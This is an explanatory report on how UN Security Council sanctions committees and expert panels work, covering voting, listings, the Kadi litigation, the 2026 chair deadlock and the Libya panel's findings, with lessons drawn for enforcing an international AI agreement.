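# UN Security Council sanctions committees and expert panels, and what they imply for enforcing an international AI agreement

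## The parts of the UN sanctions system and what each can do

United Nations sanctions are restrictions that the UN Security Council orders states to impose on a country, armed group, company or person. The Council has fifteen member states. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members, and each can veto a resolution. The other ten, the elected members, serve two-year terms. Most UN sanctions today are arms embargoes, travel bans and asset freezes. An asset freeze bars anyone from moving or using a listed party's money and property, or from making funds available to that party. A listed party is a person, company or ship on a UN sanctions list.

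The Council's decisions bind all 193 UN members, but it has no bank, navy or police of its own to enforce them. When it orders an asset freeze, a compliance officer at a commercial bank, who answers to a national regulator, has to find and block the account. When it bans a cargo, a state's coastguard or navy has to stop the ship. If an international AI agreement were enforced through the UN, or through a new agency modelled on it, that body would also have to rely on states and companies to carry out its orders.

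How well sanctions work depends on their aim. *The Changing Face of UN Sanctions*, from the UN's Department of Political and Peacebuilding Affairs (DPPA), distinguishes three aims: coercing a target into changing its behaviour, constraining it by cutting off resources, and signalling that its conduct is unacceptable. Biersteker and colleagues (2013), cited in a United Nations fact sheet (2023), judged targeted UN sanctions effective at coercion in 10 percent of cases, at constraint in 28 percent and at signalling in 27 percent. These ratings depend on guesses about what the target would have done without sanctions, so the exact figures deserve little weight, though the low rate for coercion is still worth remembering.

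### What the Charter lets the Council order

The Security Council's power to impose sanctions comes from the UN Charter, the organisation's 1945 founding treaty. Article 41 lets the Council choose measures short of armed force and call on members to apply them. The article mentions cutting economic relations, transport and communications, and breaking off diplomatic ties, but the list is open, so the Council could later freeze the accounts of named individuals. Before imposing sanctions, the Council has to find under Article 39 that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It would have to make such a finding about a violation of an AI agreement before imposing sanctions for it.

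Under Article 25, all UN members agree to accept and carry out the Council's decisions, so the measures it chooses are binding. Article 48 lets the Council require action from all members or only some, and they must act both directly and through the international agencies they belong to. Under Article 103, members' duties under the Charter prevail over conflicting duties under any other international agreement. A government therefore cannot refuse to freeze money on the grounds that an investment treaty protects its owner.

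All of these duties fall on states, so a bank or shipping company must comply only once a state has written the Council's decision into its own law.

Not every line of a resolution is binding. Lawyers generally treat what the Council "decides" as an order and what it "calls on" states to do as a request. *UN Security Council renews Haiti sanctions regime* (2026), a report by China's state news agency Xinhua, describes a resolution that contains both. The Council reaffirmed its decision that all members shall take steps against arms trafficking into Haiti, but only called on the Haitian authorities to tighten their border and customs controls.

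A substantive decision needs nine of the fifteen votes and no vote against from a permanent member. A permanent member's abstention does not block a decision, so the Haiti resolution passed with 14 votes while Russia abstained. Procedural questions, such as what goes on the agenda, also need nine votes, but the veto does not apply to them. In March 2026, the Council adopted the agenda for a meeting on Iran with eleven votes in favour, China and Russia against and two members abstaining, according to *Iran* (2026) by Security Council Report, a research organisation that follows the Council. In September, China and Russia vetoed a draft to extend the work of the experts on Iran sanctions, although the tally was the same, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*.

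A veto's effect on existing sanctions depends on whether they have an end date. Xinhua's *UN Security Council reauthorizes Yemen sanctions* (2026) describes a set of sanctions that includes both kinds. The arms embargo on the Houthis, the movement that holds much of northern Yemen, has no expiry date, so a single permanent member could keep it in place indefinitely by vetoing its repeal. The asset freeze and travel ban expire on 14 November 2027, so the same member could end them by vetoing their renewal.

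The experts who monitor sanctions nearly always work under a fixed term, usually of about a year. Kapoor (2024), in *A Primer on Subsidiary Bodies of Sanctions Committees*, a Harvard Law School guide for Council members, classes creating or renewing an expert body as a substantive decision, which a permanent member can veto. Monitoring is therefore often easier to end than the sanctions themselves. In March 2024 a Russian veto ended the expert panel on North Korea but left the sanctions in place. A Russian veto in August 2023 had ended the sanctions on Mali as well, because the sanctions themselves were up for renewal. Drafters of an AI agreement would do well to consider the expiry clauses as carefully as the voting rule.

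### Who does what

The Council creates each set of sanctions, called a regime, by resolution. It chooses the measures, writes the criteria for listing, and sets up a sanctions committee to run the regime.

Every member of the Council has a seat on every committee. A committee decides which names go on its list, considers requests for exemptions and reviews the experts' reports. Its members decide by consensus, so an elected member, who has no veto in the Council, can hold up a committee decision as effectively as a permanent member can. A committee's power over states comes entirely from the Council. When a committee lists someone, states must freeze that person's assets because the Council has already ordered them to do so for anyone the committee lists.

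Elected members normally chair the committees, but the permanent members have to agree to the allocation. The Council's working methods set a target of agreeing by 1 October of the preceding year. By 19 August 2026 the permanent members still had not agreed, so the committees had no chairs. Massoud (2026), in *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock*, reported that each month's Council president had been standing in as caretaker since January. The 2025 allocation was also very late, coming on 29 May. Security Council Report's *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) describes the 2026 gap as the longest since 1979, when the Council first recorded the allocation in a formal note. Daniel Forti of the International Crisis Group told Massoud that Russia, with implicit Chinese support, was retaliating for the return of sanctions on Iran. The elected members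 complained of disrupted work and delayed decisions on files unrelated to Iran.

A panel of experts investigates for a committee. Some panels are called groups of experts or monitoring teams, but the differences are minor. They are small for what they monitor. The panel on Yemen has four members, and in November 2026 the Council asked the UN Secretary-General to raise the number to six. The experts are outside consultants who serve in a personal capacity. They collect evidence of violations, suggest names for listing and recommend improvements, but the committee or the Council decides whether to act. Kapoor notes that the experts have no judicial or subpoena powers, and that the North Korea panel reported in 2016 that states had left about 40 percent of its requests unanswered.

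The UN Secretariat, the organisation's permanent staff, proposes experts to the sanctions committees, supports their work and sends out changes to the sanctions lists. On 24 November 2026, for instance, the committee on Libya added a ship to its list. The next day the Secretariat emailed the update to states, regional organisations and private recipients. Mr. Sanctions, a website on sanctions news, reposted the notice as *Security Council Committee concerning Libya Adds Vessel to Its Sanctions List* (2026). The Secretariat gives no orders to anyone outside the UN, so the ship becomes harder to operate only when port authorities, insurers and banks act on the notice.

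The last part of the system is the implementing state, which is any state that turns a UN decision into domestic law and applies it to the banks, ports and companies under its control. Only states can fine a bank, seize a cargo or imprison a smuggler. Even where the Council comes closest to using force, it authorises states to act. On 30 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council renews mandate of expert panel assisting Al-Shabaab Sanctions Committee* (2026), the Council renewed for a year its authorisation to intercept ships at sea. The authorisation is meant to enforce the bans on weapons, charcoal and bomb components that target Al-Shabaab, an armed group in Somalia. Navies in the area may use it, but it has an effect only if a government sends a navy there.

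The Council can compel states, which can in turn compel people and firms. If a state ignores its duty, the Council can publicly press it to comply or adopt a further resolution against it, which again requires nine votes and no veto. Permanent members and their allies have little to fear from either measure.

### How monitoring began

For most of the Council's history, nobody investigated whether states obeyed its sanctions. The Council asked for expert advice on South Africa in 1963, but that group's task was to suggest ways out of the crisis. In April 1964 it recommended economic sanctions if South Africa did not meet certain conditions. The first sanctions committee ran from 1968 to 1979 and covered Southern Rhodesia, where a white minority government had declared independence from Britain. Its members examined the Secretary-General's reports and asked governments about trade that might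 have broken the sanctions, but they depended on what those governments chose to tell them.

The Council imposed many more sanctions in the 1990s, and the committees struggled to monitor them from New York. In 1995 the Council tried a new approach, setting up a commission of inquiry with five to ten members of international standing to investigate breaches of the arms embargo on Rwanda. According to Alex Vines, who has written on UN monitoring in Africa and is cited by Kapoor, an embargo that almost nobody had enforced now came under close observation.

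The lasting model for expert panels came from the sanctions on Angola. The Council had banned the sale of arms and petroleum to UNITA, a rebel movement in the country's civil war, since 1993, but had done little to ensure compliance. In May 1999 Robert Fowler, the Canadian diplomat who chaired the Angola committee, wrote to the Council proposing two six-month panels of experts to trace UNITA's arms purchases, oil supplies, diamond trade and movement of money. The Council agreed and later merged the two into one larger panel, which included people who had worked on the Rwanda inquiry.

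In March 2000 the panel published a list of those involved in breaking the sanctions. The list covered Europe as well as Africa and included private companies and sitting heads of state. UN bodies seldom accuse governments so directly, and publicity was the only penalty the investigators could impose. It is hard to say how much they contributed to UNITA's defeat, since the war ended in 2002 only after government troops had killed the movement's leader, Jonas Savimbi. Their influence on the Council is much clearer, since panels on Sierra Leone, Liberia and Somalia soon followed, along with a monitoring body for the sanctions on Al-Qaida and the Taliban. By then the Council treated investigators as a normal part of a sanctions regime.

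### Committees and expert bodies in December 2026

In June 2024 Kapoor counted 14 regimes, each with its own committee, and nine expert bodies that served ten of those committees. One monitoring team serves both the Taliban committee and the ISIL and Al-Qaida committee, so there is one fewer expert body than committees served. DPPA gave the same figures in 2025.

Council members now disagree about the number of committees because of Iran. In September 2025 France, Germany and the United Kingdom completed a procedure called snapback, which restored the earlier UN sanctions on Iran. Most members hold that it also revived the 2006 Iran committee, bringing the total to 15. China and Russia do not recognise that committee, so they count 14. Formally, there was also a tenth expert body, for Iran, until its mandate expired on 26 September 2026 after the double veto. As of June the committee had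 not approved any of the eight people the Secretariat had proposed for that body.

| Committee | Since | Expert body |
|---|---|---|
| Al-Shabaab (Somalia) | 1992 | Panel, to 31 December 2027 |
| ISIL and Al-Qaida | 1999 | Monitoring team (2025 count) |
| Iraq | 2003 | None |
| Democratic Republic of the Congo | 2004 | Group of experts (2025 count) |
| Sudan | 2005 | Panel, on short extensions |
| Lebanon | 2005 | None |
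| North Korea | 2006 | None since 2024 |
| Iran (disputed) | 2006, revived 2025 | None since September 2026 |
| Libya | 2011 | Panel (2025 count) |
| Taliban (Afghanistan) | 2011 | Shares the ISIL and Al-Qaida team |
| Guinea-Bissau | 2012 | None |
| Central African Republic | 2013 | Panel (2025 count) |
| Yemen | 2014 | Panel, to 15 December 2027 |
| South Sudan | 2015 | Panel (2025 count) |
| Haiti | 2022 | Panel, to November 2027 |

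So there are still nine expert bodies, if the Council has also kept the five last counted in 2025. A committee can keep working without one. The North Korea committee amended an entry on its sanctions list on 13 November 2026, two and a half years after it lost its expert panel (Mr. Sanctions, *Security Council 1718 Sanctions Committee Updates One Entry on Its Sanctions List*, 2026).

Sudan's is the least settled of the sanctions regimes that still have a panel. In September 2026 the Council extended the sanctions by only four weeks to leave time for negotiation, according to *UN Security Council approves technical rollover of Sudan sanctions* (Xinhua, 2026). The United States, which drafts the Council's texts on these sanctions, wanted to widen the arms embargo from the Darfur region to the whole country, and Sudan, Russia and China objected. In October the Council extended the sanctions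 by another two months, according to *UN Security Council extends Sudan sanctions for two months* (Ali, 2026). That extension expires on 11 December 2026.

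## How a committee adds, exempts and removes names

A sanctions committee decides on names without a hearing, keeps most of its files confidential and does much of its work by letter. Its decisions therefore depend heavily on how long members have to respond to a proposal and what happens when they disagree.

### From a proposal to a published entry

A listing normally begins when a UN member state, which need not sit on the Council, proposes a name. The state submits a statement of case, which explains how the target meets the resolution's criteria and gives the evidence. It also supplies identifying details, such as a person's aliases, birth date and passport number, or the identification number that a ship keeps when it is renamed. Without these details, a bank searching for a common name may freeze a stranger's account or miss the right one.

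The chair then circulates the proposal to all fifteen members under a no-objection procedure. The UN Security Council (2023) guidelines for the Haiti committee give members five working days to object in writing, though in urgent cases the chair can shorten this, usually to no less than two. The committee on ISIL and Al-Qaida allows ten working days for a listing. If no member objects by the deadline, the proposal is adopted, even if the committee has not met or voted and no member has spoken in favour.

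After adoption, the Secretariat publishes an entry with a permanent reference number, and the committee posts a short summary of its reasons. Mr. Sanctions' *Security Council ISIL (Da'esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Amends 81 Entries* (2026) reproduces a typical notice. The Secretariat emails its subscribers, who can include any bank or individual, sends a formal letter to every state's mission in New York, and issues a press release. It also puts the combined UN list online in a format that screening software can read. The committee made these 81 changes on Friday, 20 November 2026, and the email went out the following Monday. That delay hardly matters for a technical correction, but it could matter a lot for a new name, because money can leave an account within minutes of a press release.

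### What one member can stop

Because committees decide by consensus, any of the fifteen members can block a proposal by objecting to it, whereas only the five permanent members have a veto in the Council. A member that is not ready to object can place a hold, which pauses the proposal until the member lifts it. The Haiti guidelines describe a hold as a request for more time, and members do use holds to check evidence or consult their governments, but they also use them to keep proposals from being decided.

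The Council can override an elected member's block, however. Under the Haiti guidelines, the chair may refer a proposal to the Council if consultations fail to produce consensus. An elected member has only one of the fifteen votes there, so the proposal can pass without its support, whereas a permanent member can veto it. Blocking a proposal in the committee therefore lets elected members delay it and gives them some bargaining power, but it doesn't give them the final say that permanent members have.

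The Council can also list people itself. According to Security Council Report's *Briefing by the Outgoing Chairs of the Security Council’s Subsidiary Bodies* (2025), the Haiti committee added two people in 2024, but the Council added two more names in 2025 when it unanimously adopted the resolution renewing the sanctions.

A permanent member can delay a listing for years, as China did with Masood Azhar. Azhar led Jaish-e-Mohammed, an armed group based in Pakistan that had been on the UN list since 2001. India proposed listing him in early 2016, after an attack on one of its air bases. China, Pakistan's ally, placed a hold, extended it after six months and objected outright that December. It blocked another proposal in 2017. In February 2019 a suicide bomber killed 40 Indian police officers in Kashmir, and France, the United Kingdom and the United States proposed Azhar again. China placed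 a new hold just before the ten working days ran out. The United States then circulated a draft Council resolution to list him directly, which China could have blocked only by casting a public veto. China lifted its hold, and the committee listed Azhar on 1 May 2019.

China may have had other reasons for giving way, including undisclosed diplomacy with India and Pakistan. Still, the sequence suggests that blocking a name in a closed committee is politically easier for a government than vetoing it publicly in the Security Council. It also took three years and several attempts to list the leader of a group that the committee had listed long before.

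Consensus does make a listing harder for any state to dismiss as serving one bloc, because all fifteen members have accepted it, including governments that rarely agree. That matters because the Council depends on states to carry out the sanctions. But consensus also keeps people off the list when a permanent member wants to protect them. The United States and China, as permanent members, could each block a proposal to list one of their own AI developers for breaking an AI agreement.

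### Exemptions

Every asset freeze has exemptions so that listed people can pay for food, medical care and lawyers. Under the ISIL and Al-Qaida sanctions, a state that wants to release money for basic living costs or legal fees notifies the committee, and may go ahead unless the committee decides against it within three working days. The committee's fifteen members decide by consensus, so one member alone cannot stop the release. Extraordinary expenses need the committee's approval, also by consensus, so a single objection keeps the money frozen.

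Travel bans also have exemptions, such as for medical treatment, religious duties or peace talks. From 2019 the committee on the Taliban let some of the movement's leaders travel abroad for negotiations. In August 2022 this exemption was due to renew automatically for another month unless a member objected, and Ireland, then an elected member, reportedly did. The Council's members could not agree on a replacement, and the exemption lapsed even though China and Russia wanted to keep it.

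Under some arms embargoes, a government fighting rebels has to ask a committee for permission to import weapons. If the committee refuses without giving a reason, the government may see the sanctions as an obstacle to its security. This is a problem because the committee usually relies on the same government to police the borders across which the rebels smuggle arms.

The Council has largely removed committees from decisions about humanitarian aid. Aid agencies working in areas controlled by listed groups used to risk breaking an asset freeze whenever they paid a local tax or hired a truck. Resolution 2664, adopted in December 2022, created a standing exemption for payments and goods needed for relief. The exemption at first covered the ISIL and Al-Qaida sanctions for only two years, with a review due by December 2024 (UN Security Council, 2024). The Council then extended it indefinitely.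 Agencies that qualify no longer need a committee's permission, so no committee member can put their work on hold.

### Removal from the list and the Kadi case

For years a listed person could ask the UN for removal only through a government, usually that of his home country. If it refused to help, he stayed on the list. In 2006 the Council set up the Focal Point, an office in the Secretariat that accepts petitions directly from listed people and companies. At first it did little more than forward them to the governments concerned. If none of those governments responded within three months, any committee member had another month to recommend removal. If nobody did, the petition failed, even though a proposal to add a name succeeded when no member objected.

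The case of Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, exposed the weakness of this arrangement. The Al-Qaida committee listed him in October 2001, and within days the European Union froze his assets by regulation. Kadi denied supporting terrorism and sued in the EU's courts, arguing that nobody had shown him the evidence or heard his defence. In 2005 a lower EU court declined to examine the regulation fully, because that would have meant indirectly reviewing the Security Council's decisions.

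In September 2008 the European Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, reversed that ruling. It accepted that it could not review a Council resolution, but held that an EU regulation must respect fundamental rights even when it carries out a UN decision. Kadi had received no reasons for the freeze and no chance to reply, so the court found that the regulation breached his rights to be heard, to effective judicial protection and to property. It annulled the regulation as it applied to him, but left the freeze in place for up to three months so that the EU could repair the procedure.

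The European Commission, the EU's executive, obtained a summary of the UN committee's reasons for listing Kadi and sent it to him. After considering his reply, it froze his assets again in November 2008. He sued again, and in 2010 the lower court annulled the new freeze. The Commission, the United Kingdom and the Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, appealed.

The highest court rejected their appeals in July 2013. It said that a single well-founded reason would have justified the freeze, but that EU judges had to check whether the reason had a sufficient factual basis. The authorities could show secret evidence to the judges alone. If they produced none, the judges had to decide using only the material they had. The Commission had relied on the committee's summary and had never seen the evidence behind it. The court found that some of the allegations were specific enough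 to answer, but that no evidence supported any of them.

These judgments affected the law that gave the UN list its force in Europe, not the list itself. The UN Charter still required EU members to freeze Kadi's money, while the EU's highest court would not let them do it without evidence. An international AI agency could easily put states in the same position. Evidence that a company had secretly trained a prohibited model might well come from an intelligence service or an informant inside the company. If the agency could share only a summary of that evidence, a European judge might unfreeze the company's accounts.

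The Council responded in December 2009, while the litigation was still going on, by creating the Office of the Ombudsperson, an independent reviewer for people and organisations on what is now the ISIL and Al-Qaida list. Kadi was not the only cause, since the Council had other critics besides the EU's judges, but a ruling that threatened enforcement across the whole EU was hard to ignore. According to the UN Security Council's *Guidelines of the Committee for the Conduct of Its Work* (2023), the committee amended the guidelines twelve times between 2003 and 2023. Eight of those amendments fall between the first Kadi judgment in 2005 and the last in 2013.

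A listed person can write to the Ombudsperson directly or through a representative, as the Bahamas Office of the Attorney General explains in *Procedures for Delisting* (2020). States can ask the committee to remove a name at any time. The Ombudsperson spends about four months gathering information from governments and about two more in dialogue with the petitioner, though either stage can run longer. The Ombudsperson then assesses whether there is currently a reasonable and credible basis for the listing and sends the committee a report with a recommendation.

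Under a rule in force since 2011, a name comes off the list sixty days after the committee finishes considering an Ombudsperson report that recommends removal. The committee can prevent this only if all fifteen members agree to keep the name, or if a member has the question sent to the Council. Members used neither option in the rule's first decade. The committee removed Kadi in October 2012 after an Ombudsperson review, nine months before he won his final judgment in Europe.

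The Ombudsperson is not a court, and governments decide how much intelligence to share with the office. The EU's Court of Justice said in 2013 that the UN's procedure did not give listed people effective judicial protection. The office can also be vacant, as it was for most of a year after one Ombudsperson left in August 2017 before the UN had appointed another.

People on every other UN list have to use the Focal Point. In resolution 2744, the UN Security Council (2024) replaced the Focal Point's 2006 procedure and told all the sanctions committees except the one on ISIL and Al-Qaida to revise their guidelines to match. The Focal Point now gathers information and talks with the petitioner before reporting to the committee. But whatever it reports, a name stays on the list unless the committee agrees to remove it. Several governments have long urged the Council to give all listed people access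 to the Ombudsperson. Permanent members have resisted, partly because many of the other lists are bargaining tools in particular conflicts and these members want to decide when to give them up.

People often get off a list faster with a government's support than by petitioning. According to Security Council Report, the Yemen committee removed two people on 30 July 2024 at the request of a member state. In November 2025 the Council itself removed Ahmed al-Sharaa, a former rebel commander who had become Syria's president, from the ISIL and Al-Qaida list. Fourteen members voted in favour and China abstained. China could have blocked the same decision in the committee by objecting.

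### Committees without chairs

Each committee's chair runs these procedures. The chair circulates proposals, manages requests for listing and removal, calls meetings and reports to the Council. Chairs also visit the countries concerned. In December 2024 the chair of the committee on the Democratic Republic of the Congo travelled there and to Angola, Rwanda and Uganda to discuss how states were applying the sanctions. A committee that loses its chair keeps its legal powers but has nobody responsible for running the procedures needed to use them.

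After the five-month delay in 2025, the new chairs had only seven months to learn their files and do the work, because their terms ended on 31 December under the UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2025).

The 2026 appointments went worse, and *A Second Year of Delays in the Allocation of Subsidiary Body Chairs* (Security Council Report, 2026) traces this to two disputes. The elected and incoming members had agreed on a list of chairs and sent it to the permanent members by October 2025. The permanent members did not reply until late December. The United States apparently opposed Colombia's bid to chair the Haiti committee, at a time of tension between the two countries' presidents. Colombia gave up the post in December, and several members expected a deal in January.

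The dispute over Iran then took its place. China and Russia, which do not recognise the revived Iran committee, refused any allocation of committee chairs that included it, while France, the United Kingdom and the United States refused any that left it out. Because members treat the chairs as a single package, this dispute held up all the others, including those for Haiti, Libya and South Sudan.

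Colombia, which was mediating, proposed that members agree informally on a chair for the Iran committee, which would then meet and make the appointment itself. The Council would name the other chairs separately. The three Western permanent members had strongly opposed separating the Iran post from the rest, but they gave way. China and Russia apparently still objected, because the plan required the Iran committee to meet. Closed consultations on 21 May brought no progress.

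Whom a country blames depends on its view of the sanctions. In August the elected and incoming members said that there were enough practical solutions but not enough flexibility, without naming any country. Latvia's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published their statement as *Joint Press Stakeout on Subsidiary Bodies by the Elected Members* (2026). Massoud reported that Russia's ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, complained that Western members would not reconsider sanctions whose original reasons no longer applied. Some African members share his complaint that sanctions stay in place for years without adjustment. But it does not explain why the committees on Haiti or Libya should go without a chair, and the Western permanent members had accepted the compromise that failed.

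Meanwhile, the monthly Council presidents handled urgent work as caretakers. They generally processed exemption requests and proposed listings, and between March and June they held seven informal meetings on expert reports. Some members apparently wanted them to do no more than that, because smoothly running committees would reduce the pressure to settle the dispute. The caretakers also had their own views, and when the Iran committee's report was due to go to members in May, China held the presidency and chose not to circulate it. Colombia circulated the report when it took over in June.

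A committee in this state can look much the same from outside, because its sanctions remain in force and its list stays online. But Security Council Report found that during the first half of 2026 the sanctions committees could not hear from UN agencies, or from their own experts between reports. It also found that other UN members lost the briefings at which many committees explain those reports. A petitioner or an aid agency would notice only that it had received no answer.

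Old names on a list are another sign of the deadlock, though some lists were becoming outdated long before it. The Guinea-Bissau committee has been dormant for years, but its travel ban, imposed after a coup in 2012, remains in force. The Iraq list dates from the fall of Saddam Hussein in 2003, and in August 2025 an Iraqi central bank official was still briefing the committee on the difficulty of recovering assets and getting people and companies removed from the list. The ISIL and Al-Qaida committee does better because it has to review its list every year. It completed its routine checks in 2026 despite starting the year without a chair. That November it amended the entries for 71 people and ten organisations, and the only change was a note that their review had ended on 2 November.

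At a Council debate in August 2026, Shamala Kandiah Thompson, who heads Security Council Report, suggested several changes, according to a UN (2026) transcript. The Council could fill the undisputed posts while it argues about the rest. It could appoint chairs for two years, or let a vice-chair who is staying on the Council take over when a post falls vacant. It could also set out what a caretaker may do. Security Council Report has raised the idea of assigning posts by alphabetical order or by lot. Each change would limit the harm one dispute could do, but may be hard to adopt for that reason, because a government that gains from holding up all the appointments has little reason to let them be decided separately. The founders of an AI agency would have an easier time, since they could provide from the start that every officer stays in post until a successor takes over.

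The dispute over the Iran committee was still disrupting the Council in December 2026. On 1 December members failed to adopt their programme of work for the month because they could not agree on a proposed briefing by the committee's chair, according to allAfrica's *How Liberia Plans to Steer the Choice of the Next UN Secretary-General* (2026). It is unclear from the report whether this was an appointed chair or a caretaker. Liberia, which held the presidency, went ahead with a provisional calendar. The Council's target date for agreeing on the chairs for 2027 had passed two months earlier.

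## How a panel investigates and reports

After the Security Council renews the mandate of a panel of experts, the Secretary-General appoints its members, who investigate and submit a final report before the next renewal is due.

The UN Panel of Experts on Libya served one such term between January 2025 and April 2026. The Council has banned arms transfers to Libya since the 2011 uprising against Muammar Gaddafi. The country now has two rival administrations, a UN-recognised government in Tripoli and one in the east that depends on the forces of the commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel's final report, *التقرير النهائي لفريق الخبراء المنشأ عملا بالقرار 1973 (2011)* (2026), covers the period from 26 October 2024 to 14 February 2026.

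### Appointing the experts

The Secretariat keeps a roster of candidates, some nominated by governments and others who applied directly. For each panel it looks for a mix of specialists, for instance in weapons, finance, shipping, armed groups and humanitarian law. It sends its choices to the committee, where any member can object or place a hold, as with a proposed listing. Once the committee clears the names, the Secretary-General appoints the experts and informs the Council by letter.

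Appointing a panel takes a while even when no government is known to have obstructed it. The Council extended the Libya panel's mandate on 16 January 2025. The Secretary-General made the first appointments two months later (*Letter dated 18 March 2025 from the Secretary-General*, 2025) and added the fifth and sixth experts in June (*Letter dated 5 June 2025 from the Secretary-General*, 2025). The panel therefore reached full strength almost five months into a sixteen-month mandate, and its report still had to cover events since the previous October.

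Governments have also used holds to keep panels from working. In 2021 Russia held up candidates for several panels, saying that the panels lacked geographical balance. One was the panel on the Central African Republic, which had reported that June on abuses by Russian military instructors. It went without experts for months after the Council renewed its mandate. In 2025 holds delayed the appointment of experts to the panels on Sudan and, again, the Central African Republic. The Central African Republic panel was reporting again by June 2026, according to the United Nations meeting transcript *Peace and security in Africa* (2026).

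As with listings, a hold is politically easier than a public veto, and it can stop a panel's work for months while the panel formally still exists. The founders of an AI agency could prevent such holds by letting appointments take effect unless a majority of members objected.

### Gathering evidence

A new panel usually begins by giving the committee a work plan that sets out the questions it will pursue and the countries it hopes to visit. It then writes letters in which it might ask a port authority what a ship unloaded, a registry who owns a company, or a government why its air force flew to a particular base. The Council tells states to cooperate, but a panel cannot subpoena a document, search a warehouse, seize a cargo or punish anyone who lies to it.

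A panel also cannot enter a country without permission. The Libya panel asked the Libyan authorities for visas on 4 April 2025 and got no reply. It asked again on 22 August and received them on 7 October, six months after the first request. The experts spent 16 to 26 November in Tripoli and Benghazi, where they met 24 Libyan organisations and officials. They then had less than three months until the period under review closed. Over the whole term they travelled to 14 countries and sent the committee 50 letters with updates or analysis, so the committee was hearing from them long before the final report.

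Panels cannot seize cargo themselves, so they get some of their best physical evidence from states that have. In June 2024 Italy confiscated a shipment bound for Benghazi whose papers described it as wind-power equipment. The panel examined it in May 2025 and found two incomplete aircraft bodies, painted military grey, with wings fitted to carry external loads. It identified them as parts of the FL-1, a long-range drone that can carry munitions.

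A panel also relies heavily on open and commercial data, such as company registers, ship and aircraft tracking, satellite images and videos that soldiers post online. The Libya panel used images from the satellite company Planet Labs to count cargo flights into Kufra, a desert airbase near the Sudanese border, and found 24 in 2024 and 239 in 2025. The images cannot show what the aircraft were carrying, so the panel combined the count with other indicators, including the record of the airlines involved, before concluding that the operators were breaching the embargo.

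The panel treated open sources as leads that needed further proof. In three cases of suspected arms transfers and five of suspected military training, it could not independently confirm footage beyond establishing where it was filmed. It reported those cases separately and did not count them as violations. It also reviewed its methods for risks from new technology, including artificial intelligence, which makes convincing fake images easier to produce.

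Satellites can show that a data centre exists and roughly how large it is, but not what its chips are computing. If experts monitoring an AI agreement had no right to enter data centres, they would therefore depend even more than sanctions panels do on what governments and companies gave them.

### What counts as proof

Panels take their rules of evidence from a working group of Council members that met from 2000 to 2006 to improve UN sanctions. Its final report, document S/2006/997, recommends that experts rely on authentic, verified documents and, where possible, their own observations. When they cannot inspect something, they should corroborate it through several independent sources, and give more weight to participants and direct witnesses than to people repeating what they have heard. The group of experts on the Democratic Republic of the Congo has required at least three independent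 and reliable sources for events its members could not observe.

The resulting test is usually called the "highest achievable" standard of proof. It is more flexible than the criminal standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt, because what is achievable depends on the panel's access. A panel can be almost certain what a weapon is after holding it and reading its serial number, but it can't be that certain of a finding based on telephone interviews with three frightened people. Both kinds of finding may appear in the same report, so a reader has to check the footnotes to tell them apart.

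A panel should normally give anyone it intends to accuse a chance to reply before publication. The Libya panel found that Turkish warships were visiting the port of Khoms, and Türkiye answered that the visits protected its military advisers and trainers there. The panel reported this explanation but rejected it, because two and sometimes three warships were in port at all times and rotated every two weeks or every month. Experts don't have to accept a reply, but reporting it lets readers judge whether they had good reason to reject it.

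When naming a source could put them in danger, experts leave out the name and store the evidence in UN archives. This is often unavoidable, but it limits what outsiders can verify, including courts hearing challenges like Kadi's. A court can examine photographs and shipping papers in a published annex, but if a listing rests on anonymous interviews, the court may have as little to examine as the judges in Kadi's case did.

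The 2006 standards are non-binding guidance. In *Resolution 1732 (2006)*, the UN Security Council only took note of the working group's methods "with interest" and asked its subsidiary bodies to take note as well. According to the *Compendium* of the High Level Review of United Nations Sanctions, some experts wanted firmer standards and told the review that clear, public methods would make governments feel more secure and so more willing to share information. Others doubted that one set of rules could suit panels with such different mandates.

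### The states in breach and the voyage of the Aya 1

The Libya panel distinguishes violations from non-compliance. It finds a violation when someone transfers weapons or military equipment to Libya, or trains or otherwise supports its armed forces, without a valid exemption. Non-compliance mostly means failing to take a required step, such as inspecting a suspicious ship or answering the panel's questions.

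In its 2026 report the panel identified 15 transfers and three training programmes that violated the embargo. It found five foreign states in breach (Lester 2026, *UN Panel of Experts presents annual Libya sanctions report*). Belarus and Italy had trained Libyan forces, Egypt had supplied four military transport aircraft for a parachute display at a parade of Haftar's forces, Pakistan had transferred military equipment, and Türkiye had sent the warships to Khoms. The panel also found the Tripoli government's own forces in breach for buying arms.

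It also named the United Arab Emirates, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States for non-compliance. All four had failed to give complete and accurate information to the panel or the committee, and the United Arab Emirates had also failed to inspect cargo leaving for Libya. Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members of the Council, and the United Kingdom drafts the Council's resolutions on Libya.

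The panel's finding on the container ship Aya 1 shows how it builds a case. On 18 July 2025 Operation IRINI, the European Union's naval mission off Libya, stopped the ship on its way from the United Arab Emirates to Benghazi. The ship's papers were incomplete, and inspectors opened six of its 332 containers at sea. They found twelve vehicles, which the panel later identified as military equipment from the mission's photographs. IRINI had the ship sent to Astakos in Greece, but nobody inspected it further there.

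Libya's defence ministry then claimed 154 vehicles on board. It produced an end-user certificate, in which the buyer declares who will use the goods, and argued that the sanctions committee had already approved an exemption. On 1 August IRINI let the ship go, on the understanding that it would unload in Tripoli. The ship unloaded the vehicles in Misrata and Benghazi instead.

The panel checked the ministry's account against the committee's files and the shipping papers. The ministry had applied for the exemption on 29 July, eleven days after IRINI stopped the ship, and the committee had never approved it. One of the two officials who signed the certificate did not have Libya's authorisation to do so at the time. The bill of lading, the carrier's record of who should receive a cargo, did not name the ministry as the recipient of any of the 154 vehicles.

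The panel also traced 86 armoured vehicles that the certificate did not mention. Of these, 26 were for Katiba 55, an armed group that the panel had previously linked to abuses at a migrant detention centre. The panel concluded that the delivery of all 240 vehicles violated the embargo and that IRINI had not carried out its mandate.

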